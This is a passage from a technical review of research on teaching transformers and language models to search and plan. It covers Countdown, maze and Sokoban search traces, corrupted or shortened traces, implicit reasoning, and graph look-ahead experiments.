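sequences of operations. A fifth number would raise this to 46,080.

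Zhang and colleagues give an example with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10. The search first tries 2 × 5 = 10, which reaches the target but leaves the 3 unused. It then writes out 3 + 10 = 13 and 10 − 3 = 7, marks both as failures and goes back to the start. Next it tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads only to 11 and 1. Finally it tries 2 + 3 = 5, then 5 + 5 = 10. The training data for a solution-only model would include only these last two operations.

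Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 traces with 12 strategies. Ten were breadth-first searches that kept one to five branches at each level, and two were depth-first. Half scored a position by how far the sum of its numbers was from the target, and the other half by the distance to one of the target's factors. The search reached a solution in 57 percent of the traces. The researchers trained a 250-million-parameter model on all the traces, including the failures, and a second model of the same design on 500,000 correct solutions.

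On new sets of numbers, the trace-trained model solved 51.27 percent of the problems and the solution-only model solved 25.73 percent, even though the trace-trained model had seen far fewer correct solutions (about 285,000). Its accuracy was slightly below the average of the original search programs. Those programs calculated exactly, while the model had to do its own arithmetic and made about two errors per trace.

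To find out which strategy the model used, the researchers divided the number of states its search shared with each program's search by the number of states in the longer of the two. The overlap ranged from 0.27 with one of the breadth-first programs to 0.57 with a depth-first one. They concluded that the model does not rely on any single strategy. Partial overlap with every program is weak evidence of a new strategy, though, because a model that imitated a different program on each problem would also produce it.

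### Learning from more successful searches

Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model on its own results in two ways. With STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), the model generates searches for the training problems and learns from the ones that succeed. Three rounds added about 5 points. Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment, a reinforcement-learning method, rewarded correct, short searches and added about 6 points.

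The improved models solved about 36 percent of a sample of training problems that had been left unsolved when the researchers built the dataset. Each trace came from only one of the 12 strategies, and another might have solved the same problem, so this figure isn't in itself evidence that the models discovered new methods. The models also solved about 4 percent of the problems that none of the strategies could solve. Even these problems aren't necessarily hard, because the programs discard branches that look unpromising, and an exhaustive search through all 1,152 sequences would solve every problem that has a solution. The 4 percent success rate also doesn't show how the models got past the programs' mistakes.

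A model that learns only from its own successes cannot learn from problems it never solves. *Guided Stream of Search* (Moon, Park and Song, 2024) therefore uses known solutions to repair failed searches. When the model was given the first step of a solution and left to continue, it succeeded 73 percent of the time. With the first two steps, it succeeded 92 percent of the time. But Moon and colleagues worried that training on these traces would damage the model's ability to search, because they begin with correct steps, unlike the trial-and-error searches it had learned from.

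They instead let the model fail first. In the failed trace, they replaced one of the options it had tried with the correct step, deleted everything after that point, and had the model continue from there. They did this for each intermediate step of the solution and trained the model on the successful results. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 75 percent of problems with familiar targets and 73 percent with new ones. With the same reinforcement learning but without these traces, it solved about 65 and 66 percent.

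In a repaired trace, the text before the correct step gives no reason for choosing it. Training on such traces therefore pushes the model to recognize good steps before exploring them. The written search improves, probably in part because of judgement that never appears in the text.

### One long search or many short attempts

Gandhi and colleagues compared a long written search with one short answer, so the model trained on search traces also used much more computation. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation. One model wrote a depth-first search of up to 4,096 tokens. The other, trained only on solutions, wrote many independent answers, and a problem counted as solved if any of them was correct.

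The budget was measured in arithmetic operations, so one long text uses more of it than several short texts with the same total number of tokens. Because attention relates each token to all earlier ones, a 4,096-token trace involves about 8.4 million pairs of tokens, while eight separate 512-token answers involve only about 1.05 million.

The solution-only model did better than the backtracking model on Countdown at every budget, but the backtracking model did better on hard Sudoku puzzles, which start with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how many choices the model must make in a row. A Countdown solution takes three steps, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 cells to fill. Suppose a model makes each choice correctly 80 percent of the time and cannot go back. It would get three choices right in about half of its attempts, but fifty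 in only about one in 70,000. Real choices are not independent, but this is roughly why being able to undo a mistake becomes more valuable as the search gets deeper.

Two further tests support this explanation. When the researchers joined two Countdown problems into one, the solution-only model's lead shrank and sometimes disappeared. When they filled in ten more cells of each Sudoku, the backtracking model's lead shrank at 38 million parameters, but the results for smaller models were unclear.

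Another weakness of the Countdown traces was that the depth-first program that produced them solved only 57 percent of the problems. The model that imitated the program tended to make many mistakes on the same problems where the program did. Making this model larger did not help, while the solution-only model kept improving with size. In Sudoku, where the program solved nearly every puzzle, both kinds of model improved with size.

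Qin and colleagues then trained both models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score better than the rest. The backtracking model then solved nearly 70 percent of the Countdown problems, many more than the program it had learned from had solved. The solution-only model improved to just over 40 percent on its first attempt, but it could already solve those same problems within 64 attempts before this training. The training moved much of the benefit of repeated sampling into the first answer, which fits the idea of amortization well. However, the model's answers became less varied, and extra attempts now helped much less.

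All of this depends on a reliable way to recognize a correct answer. In Countdown, a few lines of code can do that. When Qin and colleagues chose the most common answer instead, the solution-only model did hardly better than it did with a single attempt.

The comparison is less settled in general language models. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5, on competition mathematics and programming. Independent attempts did better than the same number of attempts made in sequence, where the model saw its earlier solutions, though the two methods did not use equal amounts of computation. Adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left accuracy unchanged, so long inputs did not cause the gap. The researchers attribute it mainly to a lack of exploration, because models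 that saw an earlier answer reasoned for less time and often repeated it.

*The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports the opposite at matched token budgets. On a set of difficult science questions, repeated refinement beat a vote among independent answers by 6.6 to 8.9 points. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) suggests one way to explain such disagreements, which is to treat each failed attempt as evidence about where the errors are. On that view, a failed attempt helps only if the model can use that evidence, and the models that Gu and colleagues tested often did not.

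A model can use more than one method on the same problem. *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (2025) describes training a model to split a written search into parallel threads, which eases the length and speed limits of a single long trace.

### What the models compute between tokens

A model that writes out a search still has to choose each step in its activations. In their traces, Gandhi and colleagues deliberately omitted the value of each state and the reasons for discarding branches. In the example with 2, 3 and 5, after 2 × 5 = 10 the search never writes 3 × 10, because 30 is too far from the target. A model that imitates this might calculate 30 internally and reject it, which would be look-ahead of one step. Alternatively, it might have learned that large products rarely help when the target is small.

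The same division of labour appears in chess. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters to write out small trees of moves and replies. They call this "internal search" because no outside program controls it, although the model writes the tree as text. In one position, the model's immediate estimates favour a move to d6. After writing a tree that considers three moves, it switches to a capture on g6, the only move that wins. Comparing the moves in writing corrects the model's initial choice, but the values it compares are themselves quick estimates.

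Qin and colleagues came closest to testing how much of a search a model can leave unwritten. They removed the last search step from the Countdown traces and trained a new model on the shortened version. It solved 124 of 200 test problems, compared with 102 for the model trained on full traces. They conclude that the model had internalized part of its reasoning. Dualformer takes a similar idea further by training on traces with random parts removed.

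The result shows that the model can do without the missing text, but not that it carries out the missing step internally. With only a few numbers left, a model may learn to recognize combinations that usually reach the target, just as people recognize that 25 and 4 make 100. The new model also failed on 19 of the 102 problems that the original had solved, although the paper describes the problems it solved as a superset of the original's. A model running the same search with one step hidden would probably fail on fewer of them.

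A model trained to imitate a search can fail to learn the rule behind it. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied 3-SAT, a puzzle that involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. A separate program worked out the consequences of each choice and wrote the full current state into every step of the trace, so the decision to continue or go back should depend only on the latest step. Yet when the same state followed two different histories, a transformer trained on the traces picked the same action only 71 percent of the time. It solved 16.5 percent of the puzzles when it could see the history and 4.8 percent when it could not.

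Phua and colleagues then blocked the network's attention to earlier steps but kept the same traces and training objective. This version solved 93.4 percent of the puzzles using only the current state. The model was small, with about 6 million parameters, and was trained on 5,000 traces, so larger ones may do better. Still, the first network had learned to continue a familiar sequence of steps without learning when to backtrack.

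Measuring internal planning would require examining a model's activations before its text reveals the answer. In Qin and colleagues' shortened traces, for instance, researchers could probe for the result of the missing operation at the point where the model chooses which branch to follow. If changing that result in the activations also changed the choice, the model would be using a step it never wrote. Researchers could run a similar test on a solution-only Sokoban model at its first move, before it has written anything that could serve as a search. Searchformer, Stream of Search and the comparisons with parallel sampling measure only what the models write, so they cannot show whether the models use unwritten steps.

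## Corrupting, shortening and removing the search trace

Lehnert and colleagues scored only Searchformer's final plans, so their results don't show whether its traces helped because of the search they describe. Researchers have tested this by corrupting the traces in the training data. They have also shortened or removed the traces to see whether a model that learned to write out its search can plan without doing so.

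### Checking a trace line by line

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that replays an A\* trace and looks for the first illegal step. It flags a trace that enters a wall, closes a cell that is not on the frontier, or leads to a different path from the one the model then gives. It does not check whether the search picks the most promising cell first, so a "valid" trace is a legal search of the maze but not necessarily the one A\* would have run.

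They trained networks from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30×30 cells. The networks used the design of Qwen2.5 0.5B, a small open language model, but with a vocabulary of only 944 tokens, which reduced their size to about 380 million parameters. Some networks learned from mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two cells. Others learned from mazes like Searchformer's, where 30 to 50 percent of the cells, chosen at random, are walls. The test sets had 1,000 mazes each and added two more loop-free kinds (Kruskal and depth-first) and open caves made with the Drunkard's Walk algorithm.

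On familiar mazes, correct answers usually came with valid traces. The network trained on correct Wilson traces solved 79.9 percent of new Wilson mazes, and 97.7 percent of those solutions followed a valid trace. On mazes with random walls, the figures were 56.2 and 81.1 percent. Trace validity is a strict measure because one wrong line among thousands of tokens invalidates the whole trace, even if the rest contains everything needed to find the path.

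The link between correct solutions and valid traces weakens on harder mazes. Another network learned from 50,000 Wilson mazes whose traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8 percent of new mazes in that range, and 87.9 percent of those solutions had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2 percent, and only about half of those solutions had valid traces.

Valmeekam and colleagues also conclude that the length of a model's trace has little to do with how hard the maze is, which they measure by the length of A\*'s own trace. Over all five kinds of maze, the correlation for the Wilson-trained network was 0.008. But the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the lengths, was 0.98 on new Wilson mazes and 0.02 on random-wall mazes. So the network writes longer traces for harder mazes, but only for the kind it was trained on. On 100 grids where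 the start and goal lay in open space, which A\* would solve almost at once, the network found only five paths and often wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

### Traces from the wrong maze

The main experiment paired each maze and its correct path with the search trace of a different maze. Each column below is for one kind of training data and shows the percentage of test mazes solved and, in brackets, the share of those solutions that had a valid trace. The networks trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid one.

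| Test mazes | Wilson, solution-only | Wilson, correct traces | Wilson, swapped traces | Random walls, correct traces | Random walls, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 (97.7) | 83.3 | 40.8 (89.0) | 45.8 |
| Kruskal | 6.9 | 83.2 (97.2) | 85.0 | 44.6 (93.0) | 51.0 |
| Depth-first | 0.0 | 54.0 (92.0) | 52.6 | 19.9 (85.4) | 29.0 |
| Drunkard's Walk | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 62.1 (85.2) | 95.4 |
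| Random walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.2 (81.1) | 89.1 |

Swapped traces worked about as well as correct ones for the Wilson networks and much better for the random-wall networks. Valmeekam and colleagues found the same advantage for the random-wall networks when they changed the starting weights (86.8 percent on random-wall mazes with swapped traces, 64.9 percent with correct ones) and when they shuffled the traces differently.

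Surprisingly, irrelevant traces beat correct ones by 33 points. This may be partly because a correct trace has to be as long as the search the maze requires, and a long, exact trace gives the network many chances to make a mistake. In the random-wall experiment, 31.1 percent of the correct-trace network's responses contained a malformed trace, compared with 4.5 percent for the swapped-trace network, which could write a trace of any familiar length regardless of the maze.

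Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised accuracy without making the traces more reliable. On random-wall mazes, the correct-trace network's accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, while the share of its solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. The swapped-trace network reached 98.5 percent accuracy. These results are not very surprising, since training of this kind usually rewards only the answer.

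Training on a mix of correct and swapped traces gave lower accuracy than training on either kind alone. With 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy was between 60 and 65 percent when a quarter, half or three quarters of the traces were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than correctness. Another possible explanation is that a network trained on the mixture has to learn two methods, reading the path off a correct trace and finding it without one, with only part of the data for each.

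### Three explanations, and how to test them

In the swapped data, the trace has no relation to the maze, so the maze does not help a network predict the trace. The traces these networks wrote usually started from the wrong cell and gave no information about the route. The networks must have worked out the route in their activations, either before writing the path or one cell at a time while writing it. Heading roughly towards the goal is often enough in open caves, but not in a Wilson maze, where a wrong turn at any junction leads to a dead end. The 83.3 percent on Wilson mazes is therefore better evidence of look-ahead than the 95.4 percent on Drunkard's Walk caves.

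An irrelevant trace may contribute extra computation, since every token adds a forward pass whose results later tokens can use. If so, other meaningless tokens should help too. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that irrelevant tokens can improve a language model's answers, but the gain depends on the model and on which tokens are used, so extra computation cannot be the whole explanation. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025), shortest-path models did slightly worse when their training traces contained predictable repetition. However, the training budget was a fixed number of tokens, so models trained on longer traces also saw fewer problems.

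The second explanation is that the traces have a regular format. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, suggest that a consistent pattern gives the model something to fit. They compare intermediate tokens to text added to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, even if people can't make sense of it. They call this speculative, and it doesn't explain how a fixed pattern would help a network solve a particular maze.

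Alternatively, the network may solve the maze internally and write the trace as filler. The simplest version of this explanation doesn't easily explain why the solution-only network, which had the same design, solved only 10 percent of Wilson mazes. But the traces could still help during training. Even a trace from the wrong maze shows thousands of times which cells are neighbours and how distances change from one cell to the next, and a network could use that knowledge when it writes a path.

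Tests on the trained swapped-trace network could separate these explanations without retraining. If it still solved mazes when researchers deleted the trace, the trace would have mattered only in training. If accuracy rose with the number of tokens, whatever they were, extra computation would be the better explanation. If any well-formed trace worked but a string of repeated dots did not, the format would be the better explanation. Probes could also show when the network first represents the correct turn at a junction. Valmeekam and colleagues report none of these tests.

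*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes one such test on language models trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers replaced each reasoning trace with traces of similar length from other problems and measured the probability of the model's original answer. This probability fell on average for every model, so the content of the trace affected the models' answers. The maze networks might respond differently, since they were trained to treat the trace as irrelevant.

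### Where irrelevant traces do not help

Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a larger language model with general pretraining. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces in ordinary sentences. Every version solved at least 98 percent of new Wilson mazes. On depth-first mazes, the model solved 78.2 percent after training on solutions alone, 99.3 percent with correct traces and 76.6 percent with swapped ones. They consider this largely consistent with their main result, but here correct traces helped a great deal and swapped traces didn't help. They also suspect that Qwen3 had already seen maze problems.

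*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the maze study, supports the same conclusion. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models with 124 million parameters on iGSM, a set of artificial word problems. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and facts about their organs, then asks how many organs a salt marsh has. Some of the facts are irrelevant. A program can check each step of a written solution. The training problems had up to 15 operations. A model that always answered zero would score about 15 percent.

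| Written steps in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

The swapped-trace model solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, presumably because it could do that many in its activations. At eleven operations its accuracy was 30 percent, and beyond the training range it did no better than guessing. The extra tokens gave it no advantage over the model that wrote no trace. This is evidence against extra computation as a general explanation, but it doesn't explain why swapped traces helped so much in mazes. One difference is that a maze answer is a long path, written over many forward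 passes, while an iGSM answer is a single number.

The scrambled traces are more revealing than the swapped ones because, unlike those, they were informative despite being invalid. The researchers shuffled the tokens of the opening sentences and left the rest of the solution intact, so no trace could pass the checker. But the traces still contained the right names and numbers. To write a 21 that belonged in the trace, the model had to compute a quantity equal to 21.

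Training on correct traces didn't guarantee that the generated traces were valid either. With 15 operations, 0.5 percent of the correct answers followed an invalid trace, and with 23 operations, 31.6 percent did. In some of these traces, a step used the wrong quantity, but it happened to have the same value as the right one, so the result was still correct.

### Dualformer: leaving out parts of the search

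Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Dualformer*, shortened the traces instead of corrupting them. They used Searchformer's data, with its "create" and "close" lines, and each time a maze came up in training they chose one of five versions at random:

| Version | What the trace keeps | Share of maze training |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every line | 45% |
| Level 1 | "Create" lines only | 16.7% |
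| Level 2 | "Create" lines without their costs | 16.7% |
| Level 3 | The same, with 30% of the lines missing | 16.7% |
| Level 4 | Nothing, only the path | 5% |

After training, one extra token in the prompt determines whether the model writes a trace first or outputs the path directly. The table shows the share of puzzles for which at least one of 64 responses contained an optimal plan.

| Puzzle | Solution-only | Dualformer, no trace | Complete-trace model | Dualformer, with trace |
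|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15×15 maze | 72.0% | 91.8% | 94.6% | 99.6% |
| 30×30 maze | 30.0% | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97.6% |
| Sokoban | 86.8% | 94.8% | 92.9% | 94.5% |

For Sokoban without a trace, the paper reports that Dualformer solves 94.8 percent of puzzles and solves 97.3 percent optimally. This is impossible, because an optimal plan is also a solution. The two figures are presumably swapped, and the table here uses the lower one, 94.8 percent. If they are swapped, Dualformer does equally well in Sokoban whether or not it writes out a search.

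The maze result also holds when every response is counted, not just the best of 64. Su and colleagues scored each response from 0 for failure to 1 for an optimal path. On 30×30 mazes, Dualformer averaged 0.906 without producing a trace, so at least 90.6 percent of its responses reached the goal. The solution-only model averaged 0.50.

Most of this gain came from simply mixing complete traces with answer-only examples, rather than from the dropping scheme. With 10 percent answer-only examples, Su and colleagues' model found an optimal path in 76.9 percent of 30×30 mazes without writing a trace. Raising the answer-only share further made the models worse at answering directly: they found an optimal path in 43.4 percent of mazes with a 40 percent share and 38.0 percent with an 80 percent share. Training on traces evidently taught the models something they could use even when they didn't write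 one.

This is the best evidence so far that written search can improve what a network does internally, but it doesn't show what the network learned to do. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) argues that a network has to internalize whatever the trace leaves out. Here that would mean working out the missing costs, but a learned sense of what looks promising might work nearly as well, as with the values omitted from Stream of Search. A version trained on 20×20 mazes with 30 to 50 percent walls solved almost all new mazes of that kind when it wrote a trace, but none of the 50 with 10 percent walls or the 50 with 20 percent. A general search procedure should solve emptier mazes easily. Su and colleagues suspect that the shorter prompts caused the failures.

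Dualformer seems to be weak evidence that models can learn from wrong traces, although Kambhampati and colleagues count it as further support. A trace with missing lines still names cells that A\* reached in the right maze, whereas a swapped trace describes a different maze. Some parts of a trace may also matter less than others. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), replacing the middle of a language model's reasoning made the final answer easier to predict, while replacing the beginning or end made it harder.

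### Removing the steps gradually

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) removed a model's intermediate steps a few tokens at a time. To multiply 12 by 34, the model first learned to write 48 + 360 before the answer, 408. They then kept training it while deleting tokens from the left of the working, usually eight per pass through the data, until only the question and answer remained.

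GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99 percent accuracy when the written steps were gradually removed during training, although the full working takes 246 tokens. Trained only on answers, the same model scored 29 percent with four-digit numbers and 1 percent with five-digit ones. The gains on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were smaller. Mistral 7B, a larger language model, scored 51 percent after gradual removal, compared with 38 percent when trained without steps and 68 percent when it wrote them out.

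The method is fragile. GPT-2 Small could not internalize all the steps for eleven-digit numbers, and one of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed failed. Deleting steps from the right instead of the left also worked much worse. Deng and colleagues suspect that the network can spread the early steps over all the question's positions, while the later steps depend on the early results and have only a few positions left.

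### Looking inside

No published study appears to have inspected the internals of a network trained on A\* traces, and *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors* leaves this for future work. The nearest equivalent is *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025), which used Deng's method to train a two-layer network to multiply four-digit numbers. The network got every test problem right, while the same network trained on answers alone got fewer than 1 percent right.

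To find the tens digit of 12 × 34, the network has to add 2 × 3, 1 × 4 and any carry from the units. The sum is 10, so it writes 0 and carries 1. Bai and colleagues found that heads in the first layer each attend to one digit from each number, which lets the network store the product of the two digits at the current token position. When the network writes a digit of the answer, its second layer looks up the products needed for that digit. A probe could also read the running sum (10 in this example) far more accurately from this network than from the answer-only network. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained on a symbolic reasoning task that uses token positions for storage in a similar way.

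So the network still performed a multi-step calculation after the written steps were removed. It spread the calculation over several passes, writing the answer one digit at a time and storing some products at the positions of earlier answer digits. Traces were not essential, since an answer-only network reached 99 percent accuracy when Bai and colleagues also trained it to predict the running sum from its activations. Two layers were therefore enough, but ordinary training had failed to find the right weights. None of this shows that a network can internalize a search, because multiplication follows a fixed procedure with no options to compare.

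Models trained without written steps may also learn a cruder method than step-by-step reasoning. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) used activation patching on models that solved arithmetic problems internally. The models worked step by step if the training problems always gave the facts in order. If the order varied, they relied on sums coming out the same in any order, and they failed on problems that involved subtracting a variable.

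The researchers who designed iGSM did examine the internals of their models, but they trained those models on written solutions that contain no dead ends. They cited two pieces of evidence for planning: the results of their probes and the models' habit of writing only the necessary steps. Puduppully and colleagues dispute the second. The training solutions never contain an unnecessary step, and the question always concerns the last quantity in the chain. A model that only worked towards the end of the chain would therefore appear to choose its steps.

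When the researchers asked about an earlier quantity instead, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4 to 3.7 percent, and from 1.3 to 9.6 percent in larger problems. Nearly all the unnecessary steps led towards the old endpoint, so the models do have some habit of working towards it. But more than 90 percent of the correct solutions contained no unnecessary steps. A model that always worked towards the end would have added them far more often, so these models seem to take the question into account when choosing what to calculate.

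## Training models on the answers to search problems alone

A model trained only on problems and their answers must learn to get from one to the other without being shown the steps. Researchers often study this with graph puzzles, because they can set exactly how many steps ahead the model must look. The simplest is the star graph described earlier, with *k* branches of *m* vertices each around a central start. The model receives the edges in random order, the start, and a goal at the end of one branch, and must name the first vertex on the way to the goal. Nothing near the centre distinguishes the right branch, so a model that cannot connect the goal to its branch can only guess, and is right 1/*k* of the time.

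In graphs of other shapes, distance to the goal is a poor measure of difficulty. Suppose the goal is six steps away and the only other way out of the start is a dead end after two steps. A search that has ruled out the dead end already has its answer. Abulhair Saparov and colleagues, in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, therefore define the look-ahead that a problem demands as

$$L=\min\{|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\},$$

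where *P* is the path to the goal and the $S_i$ are the other paths out of the start. In this example *L* is 2. In a star graph, where every branch has the same length, *L* equals *m*.

The best-known result on star graphs is a failure reported in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, where Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan also identified the Clever Hans cheat. They trained several models on 200,000 graphs of a single shape to write out the whole path. The models learned to reproduce the training answers but scored about 1/*k* on new graphs of the same shape. When the researchers started a model on a random branch, it nearly always followed that branch to the end, wherever the goal was.

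The same task became easy when the models had to write the path backwards. Every vertex on a branch has only one predecessor, so a model can start at the goal and trace the path back without making any choices. A network that traced the path back in its activations would be looking ahead, since it would use later vertices to choose the first one, but it would not be searching, because it would never compare the branches. Success on a star graph is therefore at most evidence of look-ahead along one line.

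### Balanced and ordinary training graphs

Saparov and colleagues used more varied graphs, in which a vertex can have several predecessors. They trained six-layer transformers on 883 million graphs of up to 41 vertices to predict the next vertex on a path to the goal. The networks were tiny, with a hidden size of 16, and every position could attend to every other, unlike in a text-generating model.

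The researchers compared three sources of training graphs. The first was ordinary graphs, which connected each vertex to a few randomly chosen earlier ones. These usually require a look-ahead of only 1 or 2, and almost never more than 6. The second was star graphs with varying numbers and lengths of branches. The third was a balanced set in which every look-ahead from 1 to 20 was equally common, with roughly 44 million graphs for each.

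To build a balanced graph, they laid a chain of *L* edges from the start to the goal and added other branches at least as long. They then attached a chain leading into the start so that a network could not identify the start as the only vertex with no incoming edges. They also added vertices with random connections, which made other local cues unreliable.

The network trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph. The one trained on ordinary graphs did poorly on deeper problems, including those with a look-ahead of 5, which occasionally appeared in its training data. The one trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on ordinary ones. Since all three networks had the same design and were trained on the same number of graphs, the difference must come from the data.

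Another network, trained on balanced graphs with look-aheads of up to 12, also handled look-aheads of 13 and 14, but nothing deeper. This is some evidence that it learned a procedure that works beyond its training range, though not that the procedure is fully general.

### How the researchers found path-merging

To find out what these networks compute, Saparov and colleagues worked backwards from the answer. For a single graph, they changed each attention weight in the last layer to zero or to a large value. If the network's score for its answer dropped, they marked the transfer of information through that weight as important. They then repeated this in the earlier layers to find weights that affected the answer or the important transfers in later layers.

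Next, the researchers tested what each important transfer depended on. Attention compares a vector computed at one position (the query) with a vector computed at another (the key). They replaced one vertex's label in the input with an unused label and recomputed only the query or only the key. If the match changed, the recomputed vector must have contained information about the relabelled vertex. Repeating this for every vertex showed which other vertices each position had information about. They could then reconstruct how that information reached the answer by linking the transfers from layer to layer.

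They then checked whether these transfers matched the path-merging algorithm. They counted a graph as explained if every vertex on the correct path reached the final position through an unbroken series of merges. In the trained networks, path-merging explained almost all of the 2,000 graphs they analysed. When they ran the same analysis on an untrained network, they did not find the algorithm.

This is good evidence of internal search, because the network works out where many vertices lead before it picks one. The evidence is incomplete, since the analysis discards transfers that fit neither path-merging nor simple copying from vertices reachable from the start or goal. Saparov and colleagues accept that the networks may also use other algorithms or heuristics on some graphs. A stronger test would be to edit the set stored at one vertex and check whether the network changes its route to match.

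The networks also merged smaller sets than they could have. They could have searched further by doubling their reach at every layer, but training didn't reward this because six layers were already more than enough for the largest graphs that fit in the input. The researchers think this is why the network trained up to 12 stopped at 14.

### Larger graphs

Even with balanced data, the share of runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew, using eight layers and 236 million training graphs. Larger networks did not solve the problem. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, they reached a mediocre solution sooner, but size had no clear effect on how much training they needed to improve on it. Text-generating transformers with rotary position encodings had the same difficulty.

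Letting the network write out its search steps helped only partly. Three-layer networks learned to continue a depth-first search at every graph size the researchers tried, which fits the theoretical result that written search needs few layers, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation per example, so they saved no computation overall. All these networks were very small compared with language models, and Saparov and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones would behave differently.

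### Learning from a single depth

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, went back to star graphs and gave their models less help. Each model trained on branches of one length only and had to output just the first vertex, so there were no later answer tokens to cheat on. Shallower problems could not serve as stepping stones either. They measured success by skill, which is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1:

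$$\text{skill}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/k}{1-1/k}.$$

An accuracy of 70 percent corresponds to a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. A model counted as having discovered a strategy at a given depth if it clearly beat guessing for at least one branch count (2, 3, 4, 5 or 10).

| Model | Training graphs per setting | Greatest depth discovered | Branch numbers solved at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
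| 1.6M-parameter transformer, from scratch | 100,000 | 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 4 of 5 |

The small transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the start, which raised its accuracy to 1/*k*. At depth 3 its accuracy then jumped to nearly 100 percent. At depth 4 it stayed at chance and began to memorize the training graphs. Giving it 16 or 32 layers instead of 8 made no difference, so the failure was not due to having too few layers to carry out four steps.

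The exact depth limits are probably less firm than the table suggests. At depth 5, Qwen 3-32B was almost perfect with four or five branches but at chance with two or three, and GPT-4o succeeded with ten branches but failed with four. Depth alone would not explain these failures, since both models succeeded at the same depth with more branches. Some of the failures may be due to luck in training. The larger models were also trained on far fewer graphs, and Xu and colleagues cannot rule out that more data would let them solve deeper ones.

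The researchers could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, so they put three solved examples in its prompt and turned off its written reasoning. It did better than guessing up to depth 7 and failed at depth 8. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which graph problems were in its training data, so this result shows what the model can carry out but doesn't establish what it could discover from answers at a single depth.

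Models could solve deeper graphs than they could learn from directly. Models fine-tuned only on five-step graphs stayed above chance on graphs of up to eight steps, though their accuracy fell with depth. Models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps did no better than chance. When the fine-tuned models failed on deeper graphs, they often named a vertex on the correct branch but too far from the start. These mistakes made up 95 percent of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors. We would expect such mistakes from a model that traces back from the goal and runs out of steps.

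The small transformer's attention patterns fit this account. On graphs with four or five branches, the early layers attended to the goal and later layers to edges progressively closer to the start. These patterns do not prove that the network relies on this information, but combined with the errors, they are good evidence that it looks ahead by tracing backward from the goal.

Writing out the steps removed almost all of the difficulty for the language models. When Xu and colleagues trained them to write the path from the goal back to the first vertex, the models learned 20-step problems in about 20 training updates. This task is much easier than the depth-first search in Saparov's experiments, because tracing back from the goal of a star graph takes one lookup per step and never reaches a dead end.

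The researchers then removed the written steps gradually, as Deng and colleagues had done for multiplication. With two branches, the small transformer learned to solve six-step graphs in one pass, twice the depth it had learned from answers alone. It failed at seven steps, and with three or more branches it got no further than three. The two-branch result shows that the model had weights available that could solve six-step graphs, but training on answers alone had not found them.

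### Why a mixture of depths helps

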